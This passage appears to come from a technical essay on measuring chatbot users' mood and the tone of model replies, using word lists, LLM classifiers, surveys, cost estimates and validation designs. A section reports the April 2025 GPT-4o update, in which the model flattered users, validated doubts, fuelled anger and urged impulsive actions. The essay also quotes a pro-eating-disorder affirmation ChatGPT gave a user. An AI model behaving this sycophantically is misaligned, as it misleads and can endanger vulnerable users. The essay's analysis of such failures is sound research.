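Now suppose the mix of topics stays the same, but the scores of 0.5% of users fall by a full point. The user-weighted average falls by 0.005 points, a third of the drop from the harmless change in topics. A full point is a very large fall, since labMT's scores for good and bad film reviews differ by only 0.17 points.

The most serious states are rarer still. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users showed explicit suicidal indicators, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users belong to more than one group. These appear to be OpenAI's latest estimates. The shares of messages are smaller, at 0.05% for explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking, 0.01% for psychosis or mania, and 0.03% for attachment.

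| Event | Change in the average |
|---|---|
| Personal chats rise from 5% to 10% | −0.0150 |
| 0.5% of users fall by 1 point | −0.0050 |
| Users with explicit suicidal indicators double to 0.30%, and the new cases fall by 1 point | −0.0015 |
| The same doubling, with a fall of 0.17 points | −0.0003 |
| Users with signs of psychosis or mania double to 0.14%, and the new cases fall by 1 point | −0.0007 |

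ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, and 0.15% of them is about a million people. If that number doubled and each new case scored a full point lower, the average would fall by 0.0015 points. An increase in personal chats from 5% to 5.5% would have the same effect. An average is much better for detecting a mild change that affects many people. If the scores of half of all users fell by 0.05 points, the average would fall by 0.025.

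Counting the users who show signs of crisis avoids this dilution, because the count doubles when cases double. But these counts are also uncertain. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can significantly change figures this low, and that it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of real cases. If its system wrongly flagged 0.05% of users, a third of an uncorrected estimate of 0.15% would be false positives.

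### Separating drift from mood

Many other things can move the line. Some of these have already happened on real services, and others are easy to foresee:

| Cause | How it could move the average | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Users answer its questions or copy its tone | Compare users who have it with users who don't yet |
| New feature | Voice or file upload changes what counts as a message | Separate series for each type of input |
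| New market | Another language has a different baseline | Separate series for each country and language |
| School terms | Homework comes and goes | Compare with the same weeks in earlier years |
| Automated traffic | One template appears thousands of times | Word shift, then remove duplicates |
| Change in logging | The sample covers different chats | Rescore old and new samples under the same rules |

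Such changes can be abrupt, as in WildChat. Zhao and colleagues ran one service with GPT-3.5 and another with GPT-4, and suspended the GPT-4 service from July to October 2023 to save money. People who wanted GPT-4 presumably left or switched during those months. The share of toxic chatbot replies also fell sharply after June 2023, which the researchers attribute mainly to an OpenAI model update on June 27.

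Following a fixed cohort of users removes the effect of new arrivals. For each person active in both periods, the operator subtracts the first score from the second, then averages the differences. Hicke and Tomlinson found that simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of Copilot conversations between April and September 2024, while text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Individual users changed little, but people who joined later behaved differently from the start. The totals alone could therefore be misread as people learning to use the chatbot for harder tasks. Where individuals did change, for instance by writing sentences 6–10% longer, the change in the whole population was about three times as large.

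Habits may be less stable over longer periods. Among the 300 donors, Karnam and colleagues found that the share who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a given month rose from around 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025. The published figures don't follow a fixed group from month to month, so part of the increase could come from donors who started using ChatGPT during that time.

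Cohorts also shrink, and the people who leave may be the ones whose mood has changed. A cohort of long-term users can't represent newcomers. An operator could start a new cohort every month and look for a fall in the average score that occurs in all of them in the same week. If the fall instead comes at the same time after joining in each cohort, such as the third month, the likely cause is that people use the chatbot differently once the novelty has worn off.

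Comparing average scores before and after a new model's release would mix the model's effect with that of anything else that happened that week, so the operator should give the model to a random half of users first. Suppose their average rises from 5.88 to 5.91 while the other half's falls from 5.88 to 5.86 because of bad news. The bad news affects both halves, so subtracting the second change from the first removes its effect. The estimated effect of the model is (5.91 − 5.88) − (5.86 − 5.88) = 0.05 points.

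This shows that the model changed what people wrote, but not that it made them happier. After GPT-4o's release, the share of conversations in which Karnam and colleagues' participants followed at least one of the model's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%. If a model keeps offering to do more, users will write "yes please" more often, whatever their mood. A word shift would list those two words near the top, and the operator could then remove them and check whether the halves still differed.

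## Scoring the emotional tone of the model's replies

The operator's second line plots the average word score of the model's replies. It depends on only the first two premises because it measures the style of a text, not anyone's feelings.

### Why replies are easier to score than prompts

The tone of a reply, unlike a user's mood, is entirely in the text, so human readers' judgments of it can serve as the criterion for validating lexicon scores. Replies also tend to be longer than prompts, which reduces random error in the scores. The operator has every reply, including those to people who would never answer a survey.

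An operator can also send 10,000 old prompts to both the current model and its replacement, then compare the tone of the two sets of replies. The prompts are identical, so a change in users or topics can't explain any difference. This works best for first messages, because later messages respond to what the old model wrote.

Replies repeat topic words from the question, so even a calm answer to a nurse's question about cancer drugs will look gloomy. If five of a reply's 60 scored words are "cancer" (1.54) and the rest average 6.0, the reply scores 5.63. Polite refusals usually contain "not", which has a labMT rating of 3.86, so a stricter safety policy could make a model look gloomier.

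Stock phrases raise the score. If a model starts ending every reply with "Happy to help!", regular users will soon stop noticing the phrase, but the word "happy" (8.30) alone will still add about 0.04 points to a reply whose 60 other scored words average 6.0. Using the same prompts for both versions removes differences in what users ask about, but differences in refusals and stock phrases remain, and a word shift would reveal them.

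### How positive is model-written text?

Word-list comparisons of model and human writing mostly find that models write more positively, but they use text that researchers asked models to write rather than ordinary chatbot replies. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) compared interviews and tweets by speakers of that dialect with imitations by three models. On VADER's scale from −1 to 1, the average sentence scored 0.135 for the human texts, 0.146 for Gemma 2, 0.160 for Llama 3 and 0.260 for GPT-4o-mini (labelled "GPT-4o" in the results).

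Only GPT-4o-mini scored clearly more positive than the people, and sentence length may explain some of the difference. VADER adds up the scores of the emotional words in a sentence before rescaling the total, so a longer sentence can score further from zero. In the interviews, GPT-4o-mini's sentences were about 50% longer than the human speakers'.

The group that developed labMT has also applied it to model output. In *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings*, Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025) had seven models, including GPT-5, answer questions about politics, religion and gender in Bangladesh while playing roles such as a Hindu or a party supporter. With the standard neutral band, the models' answers averaged 5.99, compared with 5.60 for people who belonged to those groups. This 0.39 gap is more than twice the one between good and bad film reviews.

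The word shift suggests that much of this gap comes from the content of the answers. The models used words like "freedom", "harmony" and "support" more often, and "violence", "corruption" and "failure" less often. In one published example, a human supporter of the Bangladesh Nationalist Party accuses the party's rival of deliberately distorting history, while GPT-5 in the same role writes that the title "Father of the Nation" shouldn't be monopolised. GPT-5's answer is more diplomatic but not especially cheerful.

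*Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (Bian, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated chatrooms, in which eight models each talked to copies of themselves, with two collections of human chats. VADER scored the models' messages as more positive than the human ones, except that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did not differ significantly from one of the human collections. Both reasoning models scored as less positive than the other six. The models also used fewer words of negation and disagreement than people did, so a word list could detect agreeableness even in messages that weren't cheerful.

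*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) found a shift in the same direction on a real service, where petitions became modestly more positive, again by VADER, after the site added an AI writing tool. GPT-5 is the newest model in any of these comparisons, and several generations have followed it, so the comparisons are a poor guide to how positive an operator should expect replies to be today.

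### Cheerful replies win votes

LMArena is a website where people see replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* by Chen, Chiang and colleagues estimated how much tone affects these votes. The researchers had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sort the chatbot's side of each conversation into five classes, from "very negative" to "very positive". They told it to ignore the user's messages and the pleasantness of the subject, whereas a word list can't separate a reply's tone from the pleasantness of its subject.

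They then fitted a logistic regression that predicts which model wins from the two models' identities and the style of their replies. A positive coefficient means that a feature goes with winning more often than the models' underlying strength would predict:

| Tone of replies | With length and formatting in the model | With only tone and emojis |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |
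| Positive | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Neutral | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Negative | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Very negative | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |

Length had a much larger coefficient (0.2381), and the emoji coefficient was close to zero (−0.0039). The tone coefficients shrank when the regression included length and formatting, probably because cheerful replies tend to be longer and more elaborately formatted. After the full adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, and Claude 3.7, which has a more subdued style, rose.

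In head-to-head comparisons, very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These raw rates partly reflect which models write cheerfully, and even the regression can't rule out that cheerful replies are better in other ways. Surprisingly, very negative replies beat negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that some users had asked for insults, with prompts like "Roast me".

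A reply labelled negative can still be a good one. LMArena's sample of a "very negative" reply responds to a user who asks when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. The model answers that this never happened and calls the question nonsense, which is blunt but correct. An operator who treated a falling tone score as a fault would penalise corrections like this.

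The votes also suggest why models' tone might become more positive. If people prefer cheerful replies, training on their preferences will tend to produce more of them. Bian and colleagues also found that the preferred replies were more positive than the rejected ones in two datasets that developers use for such training.

### Why the two lines move together

An operator should never pool both sides of a chat into one score, because the model's words can hide a change in the user's tone. In LMArena's example of a "very positive" reply, the model answers an eight-word question about an actor's dog with more than 300 enthusiastic words. If users write 5% of the scored words and their average score falls by 0.1 points, the pooled score falls by only 0.005. A rise of 0.01 points in the model's average would more than cancel that.

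Separate lines for users and replies are still not independent, because models respond to users' tone. *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) analyzed conversations with companion chatbots, extracted from more than 30,000 screenshots posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. A neural classifier scored each turn from 0 to 1 for several emotions. When a user's joy score was 0.3 higher, the chatbot's next turn scored about 0.1 higher on joy. When a user's anger score was 0.3 higher, the chatbot's next turn scored only about 0.03 higher on anger. The reply line for such a service would therefore reflect users' good moods more than their anger.

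Users usually set the emotional tone of the chats. For seven of the eight emotions, the user was more often the first to express the emotion strongly. But the chats came from posted screenshots, and people tend to post unusual ones. The typical chat also had only five turns, which left the chatbot little time to influence the user.

Studies disagree on whether the chatbot's tone influences the user's. In the experiment on happiness after conversations, where the chatbot was more positive than the user in 90% of cases, the user's sentiment followed the chatbot's previous message more closely than the user's own previous message. In *Alignment, Exploration, and Novelty in Human-AI Interaction*, Fundal, Rambøll and Olsen (2025) studied 27 stories that visitors to a science museum wrote by taking turns with a language model, with 3,230 human contributions in all. The model's tone followed the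 visitors' tone, but the visitors' tone showed no reliable relation to what the model had just written.

The different tasks could explain this. People describing their own troubles to a sympathetic chatbot may adopt its tone, while someone continuing a story may enjoy killing the model's cheerful hero. The museum's visitors also took over one another's stories. Ordinary requests for code or recipes resemble neither situation, so the size of the effect in a normal log is unknown.

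An operator who tested a new model on simulated users would probably overestimate how much it changes the tone of real ones. When Fundal and colleagues replaced the visitors with a second model, each model's tone affected the other's. *Don't Get Too Excited* (2025) also found that, with some models, two agents that started with opposite moods became more alike as they talked.

### An experiment with set emotions

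Because a log can't show what caused what, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human Is AI?*, assigned emotions at random. Participants asked GPT-4o to write a toy company's public response to health complaints, and then asked it twice to improve the text. Depending on their group, they praised it, expressed anger, told it to be ashamed, or stayed neutral. Four raters who didn't know the groups scored the improvement from 1 to 5:

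| Emotion that participants expressed | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| Praise | 3.70 |
| Anger | 3.53 |
| Blame | 3.32 |
| None | 2.84 |

Praise and anger both led to significantly more improvement than neutral requests, while the result for blame could be chance. So the emotion in a prompt can change the substance of a reply. The raters judged quality rather than tone, however, so the experiment doesn't show whether angry prompts get gloomier replies. (The participants also answered an ethical dilemma, but the paper's summary and its statistics disagree about which emotion had which effect.)

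Afterwards, participants wrote an email, without AI, to a subordinate who had forgotten a safety test. Those who had blamed ChatGPT expressed more negative emotion (2.21) than those who had praised it (1.38). People's tone can therefore carry over from one exchange to the next, even when a researcher told them to adopt it. A harsher message in a monitored conversation may partly reflect how the user has just been writing.

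### Comparing one turn with the next

An operator can partly untangle the two sides by looking at the order of messages within a conversation. Let Uₜ be the tone of a user's message and Rₜ the tone of the reply to it. Two regressions describe the exchange:

- reply: Rₜ = a + βUₜ + noise
- next message: Uₜ₊₁ = c + δRₜ + κUₜ + noise

β measures how strongly the model follows the user, and δ how strongly the user follows the model. The second regression has to include Uₜ. A gloomy user tends to stay gloomy, and the model's reply picks up some of that gloom, so Rₜ would predict Uₜ₊₁ even if users ignored the model's tone completely. Giving each conversation its own a and c removes constant differences between topics, such as the low scores of every message in a chat about cancer.

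The estimates help show which side changed first. Suppose, for simplicity, that κ = 0, β = 0.3 and δ = 0.2. If an update raises the model's own tone by 0.1 points, the two sides influence each other until replies settle 0.106 points higher and users' messages 0.021 points higher. If users' own tone instead falls by 0.1 points, their messages settle 0.106 points lower and replies 0.032 points lower. The side whose score moves more is more likely to be the source of the change, provided that only one side's own tone changed and the word list works equally well on both.

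These comparisons can mislead in short conversations. Fundal and colleagues divided each visitor's session into three parts and measured the gap in tone between visitor and model in each. When the gap grew between the first and second parts, it tended to shrink between the second and third, and the slope of the second change on the first was −0.68. They call this a "rubber-band effect" and suggest that constraints in the model pull the tone back. But noise alone would give a slope of −0.5, because a chance high value in the middle part produces a rise before it and a fall after it. The simulated conversations had a slope of −0.45, close to the value for noise.

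The order of messages also doesn't prove that one influenced the other. When a user goes from describing a problem to thanking the model for a solution, both the user's messages and the replies will become more positive because the task is going well. To measure δ, an operator would have to vary the warmth of replies at random while keeping their content the same. Even that experiment would only measure the effect on what users write, not on how they feel.

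### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One test of the reply line is a well-documented failure of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI finished rolling out an update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model sycophantic, meaning that the model told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

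OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

OpenAI's checks before launch missed the model's sycophancy, which none of the launch evaluations tracked. Automated evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but OpenAI launched it because the evaluation and A/B test results were positive.

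That A/B test could easily have included a word score, which might well have changed. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that users noticed ChatGPT opening replies with words like "Perfect", "Fantastic" and "Excellent". If each reply gains two such words rated 8, and its 60 other scored words average 6.0, the score rises by 2 × (8 − 6)/62, or about 0.065 points. A large service would detect that rise within hours.

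But the other symptoms would lower the score. A reply that fuels a user's anger will contain angry words. Suppose only 10% of replies gain the two flattering words, while 3% gain four angry words rated 2.5. The flattery raises the average by 0.0065 points and the anger lowers it by 0.0066, so the average barely changes while both problems get worse. Counting very positive and very negative words separately would avoid this cancellation.

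Even a clear rise in the score would have added little to what OpenAI knew, since its testers had already noticed the change in tone. The company lacked evidence that the change was harmful, and tone alone can't provide it, because a deliberate increase in warmth could raise the score just as much as accidental flattery. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes a later case in which many users complained that GPT-5 had lost the rapport they had with GPT-4o, and in October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive announced a version with more of the personality they had liked.

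### Telling flattery from warmth

Whether praise is flattery depends on what the user did to earn it. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a child and a mathematics professor who each solve 5 + 5. "Great job!" is kind to the child and absurd for the professor, but a word-happiness lexicon gives it the same score in both cases.

To test how much this context matters, the researchers had a language model rate how strongly each reply praised the user, then compared the total with human judgements of whether the praise was excessive. The amount of praise alone reached an AUROC of 0.851. Adding the quality of the user's contribution and the user's expected ability raised it to 0.919. A GPT-5.4 judge that only read the conversation reached 0.700.

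The figure of 0.851 came from a program that could tell praise for the user from other positive language. A word list would probably do worse, because it would also count "excellent" in a hotel recommendation. The amount of praise scored only 0.758 against the judgements of two experienced teachers who had no part in developing the method.

The topic also matters. By this method, Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users excessively in 41.9% of replies about moral questions and 0.3% of those about chemistry. The overall rate could therefore rise if a larger share of conversations were about moral questions, even if the model hadn't changed.

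Sycophancy can also increase without any praise. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) reports that adjusting a model's internal activations can strengthen or weaken its praise separately from its agreement with users' mistakes. A model could therefore endorse more errors without changing its tone. It could also endorse harmful behaviour in beautiful language. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations and received "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

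Treating all warmth as a warning sign would also be a mistake, because a reply can be both warm and honest. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who believes the earth is flat and has just been humiliated for it. A good reply would be kind about the humiliation while still being firm that the earth is not flat. The paper therefore scores honesty and emotional support separately. It found that models under pressure tended either to give in or, when told to put accuracy first, to become cold. An operator who tried to reduce sycophancy by lowering the tone score could end up with a colder model that was no more honest.

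Warmth is some evidence of sycophancy. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training models to be warmer increased their errors by 11 percentage points when users stated false beliefs. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), 13 small open models played characters of varying agreeableness, and the more agreeable characters were significantly more sycophantic in only nine of the models. A sudden rise in the reply line is therefore a reason to read some replies or to test for sycophancy directly. Anthropic does this with an automated audit of about 4,000 investigations per model. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and Opus 5 averaged 1.77 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better.

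No published study appears to have scored GPT-4o's replies with a word list before, during and after the April update. An outside researcher could do this with the donated histories in InVivoGPT, which cover those dates. At the collection's average rate of about 120 conversations a day, the three days when the update was fully live would supply roughly 360. With a correlation of 0.05 between words in the same conversation, the standard error would be at least 1.5 × √(0.05/360), or about 0.018 points. That is small enough to detect two flattering words in every reply (0.065 points), but far too large to detect them in one reply out of ten (0.0065 points).

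## Language-model classifiers, surveys and how to validate a monitor

Word lists are much cheaper to run than language models, which used to be a strong reason to choose a word list. Language models are now so cheap that few operators would notice the saving. A language model's labels still need to be checked against what users report, and checking them costs far more than producing them.

### What it costs to label a million conversations

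Suppose each conversation contains 1,500 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), the instructions add 500, and the answer takes 10. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, lists GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's model for simple high-volume work, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. One label for each of a million conversations would cost:

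- input: 1,000,000 × 2,000 = 2 billion tokens, or $200
- output: 1,000,000 × 10 = 10 million tokens, or $5

Having the model reason for 300 tokens before each answer would add $150. The cheapest models from Xiaomi and DeepSeek in Franzen's table would cost about $283 and $306 for the basic job. A word list would cost pennies, so it saves roughly $200 per million conversations.

In early July 2026 the saving was ten times as large. *Sol now costs over 20% less* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, gives the prices of GPT-5.6 Luna, the previous version, at that time as $1.00 and $6.00 per million tokens, so the same job would have cost $2,060. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that these prices fell to $0.20 and $1.20 at the end of that month, which reduced the cost of the job to $412.

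Prices will probably keep falling. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. At that rate, the $205 job would cost about $16 a year later. But they also find that the decline slows over time, to 4.7-fold a year two years after a level of performance is first reached. Language models have been able to label tone for years, so the slower rate seems a better guess, and it would bring the cost to about $44. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, put the general decline at 5- to 10-fold a year. Neither paper's estimates come from labelling emotions.

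An operator can also label a random sample. If a label applies to 10% of conversations, labeling a random 10,000 costs about $2 and gives a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. Rare states require a larger sample. A label that applies to 0.15% of conversations would turn up about 15 times in 10,000, compared with 1,500 times in a million.

### OpenAI and MIT's 25 classifiers

An LLM classifier is a large language model instructed to label or rate a conversation. Phang, Lampe and colleagues wrote 25 of them, in two tiers, for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). Five check a whole conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues or dependence on the chatbot. The other 20 check for more specific behavior, and each runs only if a related top-tier classifier has returned a yes. Twelve of these cover the user's messages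 (for example, whether the user is seeking support or sharing personal problems), six cover the model's messages (for example, whether it uses a pet name or claims to be sentient), and two cover an exchange between the user and the model.

Running one label on a million conversations would cost $205, so running all 25 would cost $5,125. Using tiers, with the top five labels run on every conversation and the other 20 on one in ten, would reduce that to $1,025 + $410 = $1,435.

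The instructions also tell the model to disregard the content of any story the user wants help writing, which a word list can't do, so a murder in a novel shouldn't count as the novelist's distress.

Phang and colleagues applied the classifiers to text transcripts of more than 3 million conversations in Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to ChatGPT aloud. They compared "power users", who had been among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day, with randomly chosen users of it. Power users triggered every classifier more often.

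Even among power users, emotional conversations came mostly from a few people. Phang and colleagues studied about 6,000 power users who wrote or spoke mainly in English. For most classifiers, the typical user triggered the label rarely or never, often in less than 1% of conversations, while a small number triggered it in more than half. They warn that effects on such a small group may disappear in a platform-wide average.

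### Did the labels match what people reported?

A pop-up survey collected 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from power users. Only around 400 respondents had enough English conversations to compare their answers with the classifiers' results. Those who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the top-tier labels more often, along with labels such as seeking support and expressing affection.

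This agreement is some evidence that the labels mean what they appear to mean, but part of it comes from how the classifiers were defined. One classifier lists calling the chatbot a friend among its signs of loneliness, and another gives "You're a great friend" as an example of affectionate language. All 11 survey questions were about ChatGPT, and none were about whether people were happy or satisfied with their lives, so the survey can't validate the labels as a measure of wellbeing.

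The 28-day trial is more informative. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed it, and randomly assigned them to text or one of two voice personalities, and to personal topics, practical topics or no set topic. Participants answered questionnaires about loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. People who were lonelier at the start triggered the classifiers more often during the trial, as did people with less social contact. People with higher early levels of dependence or problematic use did not, even though two of the top-tier classifiers target those states.

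Heavy use, which an operator can measure from timestamps alone, was also a warning sign. Participants who used ChatGPT for longer triggered more labels, ended up lonelier, and had a larger decline in contact with other people (r = −0.217). That correlation accounts for about 5% of the variation in how much social contact changed. The study didn't assign anyone to use the chatbot more, so heavy use may be a result of isolation as well as a cause.

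In an earlier sample of 398,707 ordinary platform conversations, most labels were 3 to 10 times as common in voice chats as in text chats. But when the researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text in the trial, they found no clear sign that voice caused more emotional conversation. People who want that kind of conversation probably choose voice, so label counts could rise with voice use only because the mix of users has changed.

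### Known faults of the classifiers

Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples and give no error rates. They describe the results as descriptive statistics rather than precise readings of single conversations. (They later wrote 53 more detailed classifiers, each with its own validation set, but used them only on the trial.)

Longer conversations are more likely to be falsely labeled. The trial labeled a conversation if any message triggered the classifier. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, independently of one another. A conversation with 5 relevant messages then has about a 5% chance of a false label (1 − 0.99⁵), and one with 100 has a 63% chance. Heavy users have longer conversations, so these false labels can create an apparent link between heavy use and emotional need.

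The researchers' remedy is to work out how often a label would appear if every conversation had the same length. If m of a conversation's N messages trigger the classifier, the chance that a random selection of K messages includes at least one of them is

adjusted score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

where C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N. A single flag among 100 messages gives an adjusted score of 0.10 for K = 10, instead of 1. The adjustment lowered the scores of the heaviest users relative to the others but left the overall pattern much the same. The main results use the unadjusted scores.

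The classifiers covered only English. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* reports that the participants were in the United States and that both parts of the research excluded users who reported being under 18. The research is therefore weak evidence about how the labels would work for teenagers or for a service with users in many countries.

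### How Anthropic measured tone

Anthropic's study of support conversations used a single rating of tone instead of many yes-or-no labels. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, rated users' messages on five levels from "very negative" to "very positive", which the researchers converted to a scale from −1 to 1. They included only conversations with at least six user messages. The *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) contains the full rating instructions.

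Under these instructions, the model must ignore the subject and judge only how the writer expresses emotion. That would correct the low score a lexicon gives a nurse's question about cancer drugs. But the model must also rate "I feel such peace thinking about death" as positive. That rating is defensible in a study of expressed tone. In a wellbeing monitor it is dangerous, because someone planning suicide could have written the sentence. An operator who adopts an existing classifier therefore has to check how it defines "positive" as well as how accurate it is.

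| Test of the tone rating | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Film reviews (positive or negative) | 92.4% |
| Sentences from film reviews (positive or negative) | 84.1% |
| Tweets (positive, neutral or negative) | 67.6% |

The best published result for the tweets was 73.4%. Anthropic attributes most of the disagreements between its model and the benchmarks to differing definitions, because the model rates the tone of the language while the benchmarks often record an opinion about something. For comparison, labMT's F1 was 0.63 on whole film reviews and 0.54 on single sentences. Those figures come from a different test, but the gap is too wide for the difference in tests to explain much of it.

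None of these benchmarks contains chatbot messages. Three people labelled 100 conversations that users had chosen to send to Anthropic, for instance as feedback. They agreed with Claude on 84.3% to 93.9% of labels, but the labels covered the type of conversation and whether Claude had pushed back, not tone. The study didn't analyse individual users over time, as Anthropic acknowledges, so it can't show whether people whose messages became more positive felt better a week later.

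OpenAI's crisis estimates from October 2025 don't depend on tone, so they can include someone who calmly describes a plan for suicide.

### Comparing the methods

| | Word list | Small trained model | LLM classifier | In-product survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per million conversations | Pennies | Perhaps $10, plus training examples | About $200 per label | Little money, but users' time |
| Match with people's own reports | labMT: none on Facebook (−0.02) | 0.26 on Facebook | 0.64 when people described emotional events | It is the report, from those who answer |
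| Transparency | Exact share of every word | Hard to interpret | Readable instructions, opaque decisions | Readable question |
| Stability | Fixed until someone edits it | Fixed until retraining | Can change with each model | Fixed wording, changing respondents |
| Languages | A separate list and baseline for each | Training examples for each | Many, with uneven accuracy | Needs careful translation |
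| Privacy | Can run on the user's device | Can run where the text is stored | May send text to another company | Reads no messages, but asks about feelings |

(The Facebook figures are correlations with life satisfaction, and the 0.64 is with self-rated valence.)

Quan and colleagues provide the fairest comparison of accuracy, because both methods scored the same sessions. The language model's correlation was twice the lexicon's. The AUROC of 0.591 for depressive symptoms in ChatGPT histories suggests that accuracy will be lower in ordinary chats.

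A small model trained on survey answers may be underrated, because it learns which words go with wellbeing in practice, regardless of how raters score them. Kjell and colleagues report that methods for predicting the life satisfaction of US counties from Twitter improved over about a decade from r = 0.37 to r = 0.54, compared with 0.35 for income. They recommend a separate model for each part of wellbeing, since a model trained on life satisfaction predicts life satisfaction better than it predicts happiness. A chatbot operator would first need to collect survey answers, and would have to retrain the model when people's habits change.

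An LLM classifier's results can jump when its provider retires a model and the operator has to switch to a new one. To measure the jump, the operator can label the same archive of conversations with both models. If the old model labels 5% of the conversations as showing loneliness and the new one labels 6%, the change of model explains a rise from 5% to 6% in the live series on the day of the switch. Running an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and keep, avoids forced changes and keeps the text on the operator's own computers.

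A word list therefore has fewer advantages than it did a few years ago, but it still has some. An outside auditor can recompute its scores from a public list and a table of word counts, without access to any conversations. A word shift shows exactly which words caused each change in the score, whereas a language model's explanation of its label may not describe how it produced the label. A list is also small enough to run inside a phone app that sends the operator only daily totals.

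The word list also helps catch faults in a classifier. If the classifier's score drops overnight and the word list's score doesn't, someone should check whether the classifier's model or instructions changed. If both scores drop and the word shift shows that the drop comes from "error" and "failed", the cause is more likely to be a surge in pasted logs.

### A validation study

All these methods need the same test before anyone uses them to track wellbeing. An operator could run it in seven steps:

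1. **Write down the purpose and threshold.** The operator decides how large a change in mood would matter, say 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and publishes the analysis plan before seeing any data.
2. **Invite users at random.** Each week, the app picks random users at random times and asks for consent and one answer: "Overall, how did you feel over the past 24 hours?" The invitation shouldn't depend on what someone has just written, and it should appear in every version of the app. OpenAI's pop-up appeared only on the web, although the voice mode began on phones.
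3. **Link answers to scores.** A program scores the user's messages from the same 24 hours with every method under test, then stores the scores and the answer without the text. People who sent no messages stay in the study, because their silence may be related to their mood.
4. **Ask the same people again.** Five answers each over three months would show whether a person's score moves when that person's mood does.
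5. **Check groups separately.** The operator repeats the analysis by language, gender and type of task. Two people who report the same mood should get similar scores, and a given change in mood should move their scores by similar amounts.
6. **Test known events.** The operator predicts in advance how mood will respond to a holiday, a national tragedy or a long outage, and compares the score with the survey. The list should include changes that oughtn't to affect mood, such as a larger upload limit. A score that moves as much for those as for a tragedy has failed.
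7. **Repeat after each model release.** A new model changes how people write, so the link between words and mood may change with it. A small permanent survey makes this much easier than starting again each time.

Step 4 matters most for a daily line. Let yᵢₜ be the mood of user i on day t, sᵢₜ the score of that day's messages, and s̄ᵢ the user's average score. The analysis splits the score into two parts:

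yᵢₜ = a + B s̄ᵢ + W(sᵢₜ − s̄ᵢ) + uᵢ + noise

B measures whether people with higher average scores are happier than other people. W measures whether someone is happier than usual on days when their score is higher than usual. The term uᵢ accounts for lasting differences between people. A method can have a strong B because it detects a cheerful writing style, yet have a W of zero. Such a method might help compare users but would be useless for tracking changes in their happiness over time.

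The within-person correlation will probably be small, so the study needs many answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.05 at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about 3,140 independent deviations from people's own averages. Five answers from one person provide four independent deviations, so the study needs about 785 people. Each group in step 5 also needs about 785 people.

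Data for a first attempt exist already. Participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial rated the valence of their emotions after their daily session, and the researchers analysed the 31,857 conversations that they had during the study. Phang and colleagues compare the labels with loneliness and the other questionnaires, but not with these daily ratings. With up to 28 ratings from each of 981 people, the trial could detect a within-person correlation as small as 0.02. (Two-thirds of participants had assigned topics, so the third with no set topic would be the best guide to ordinary use.)

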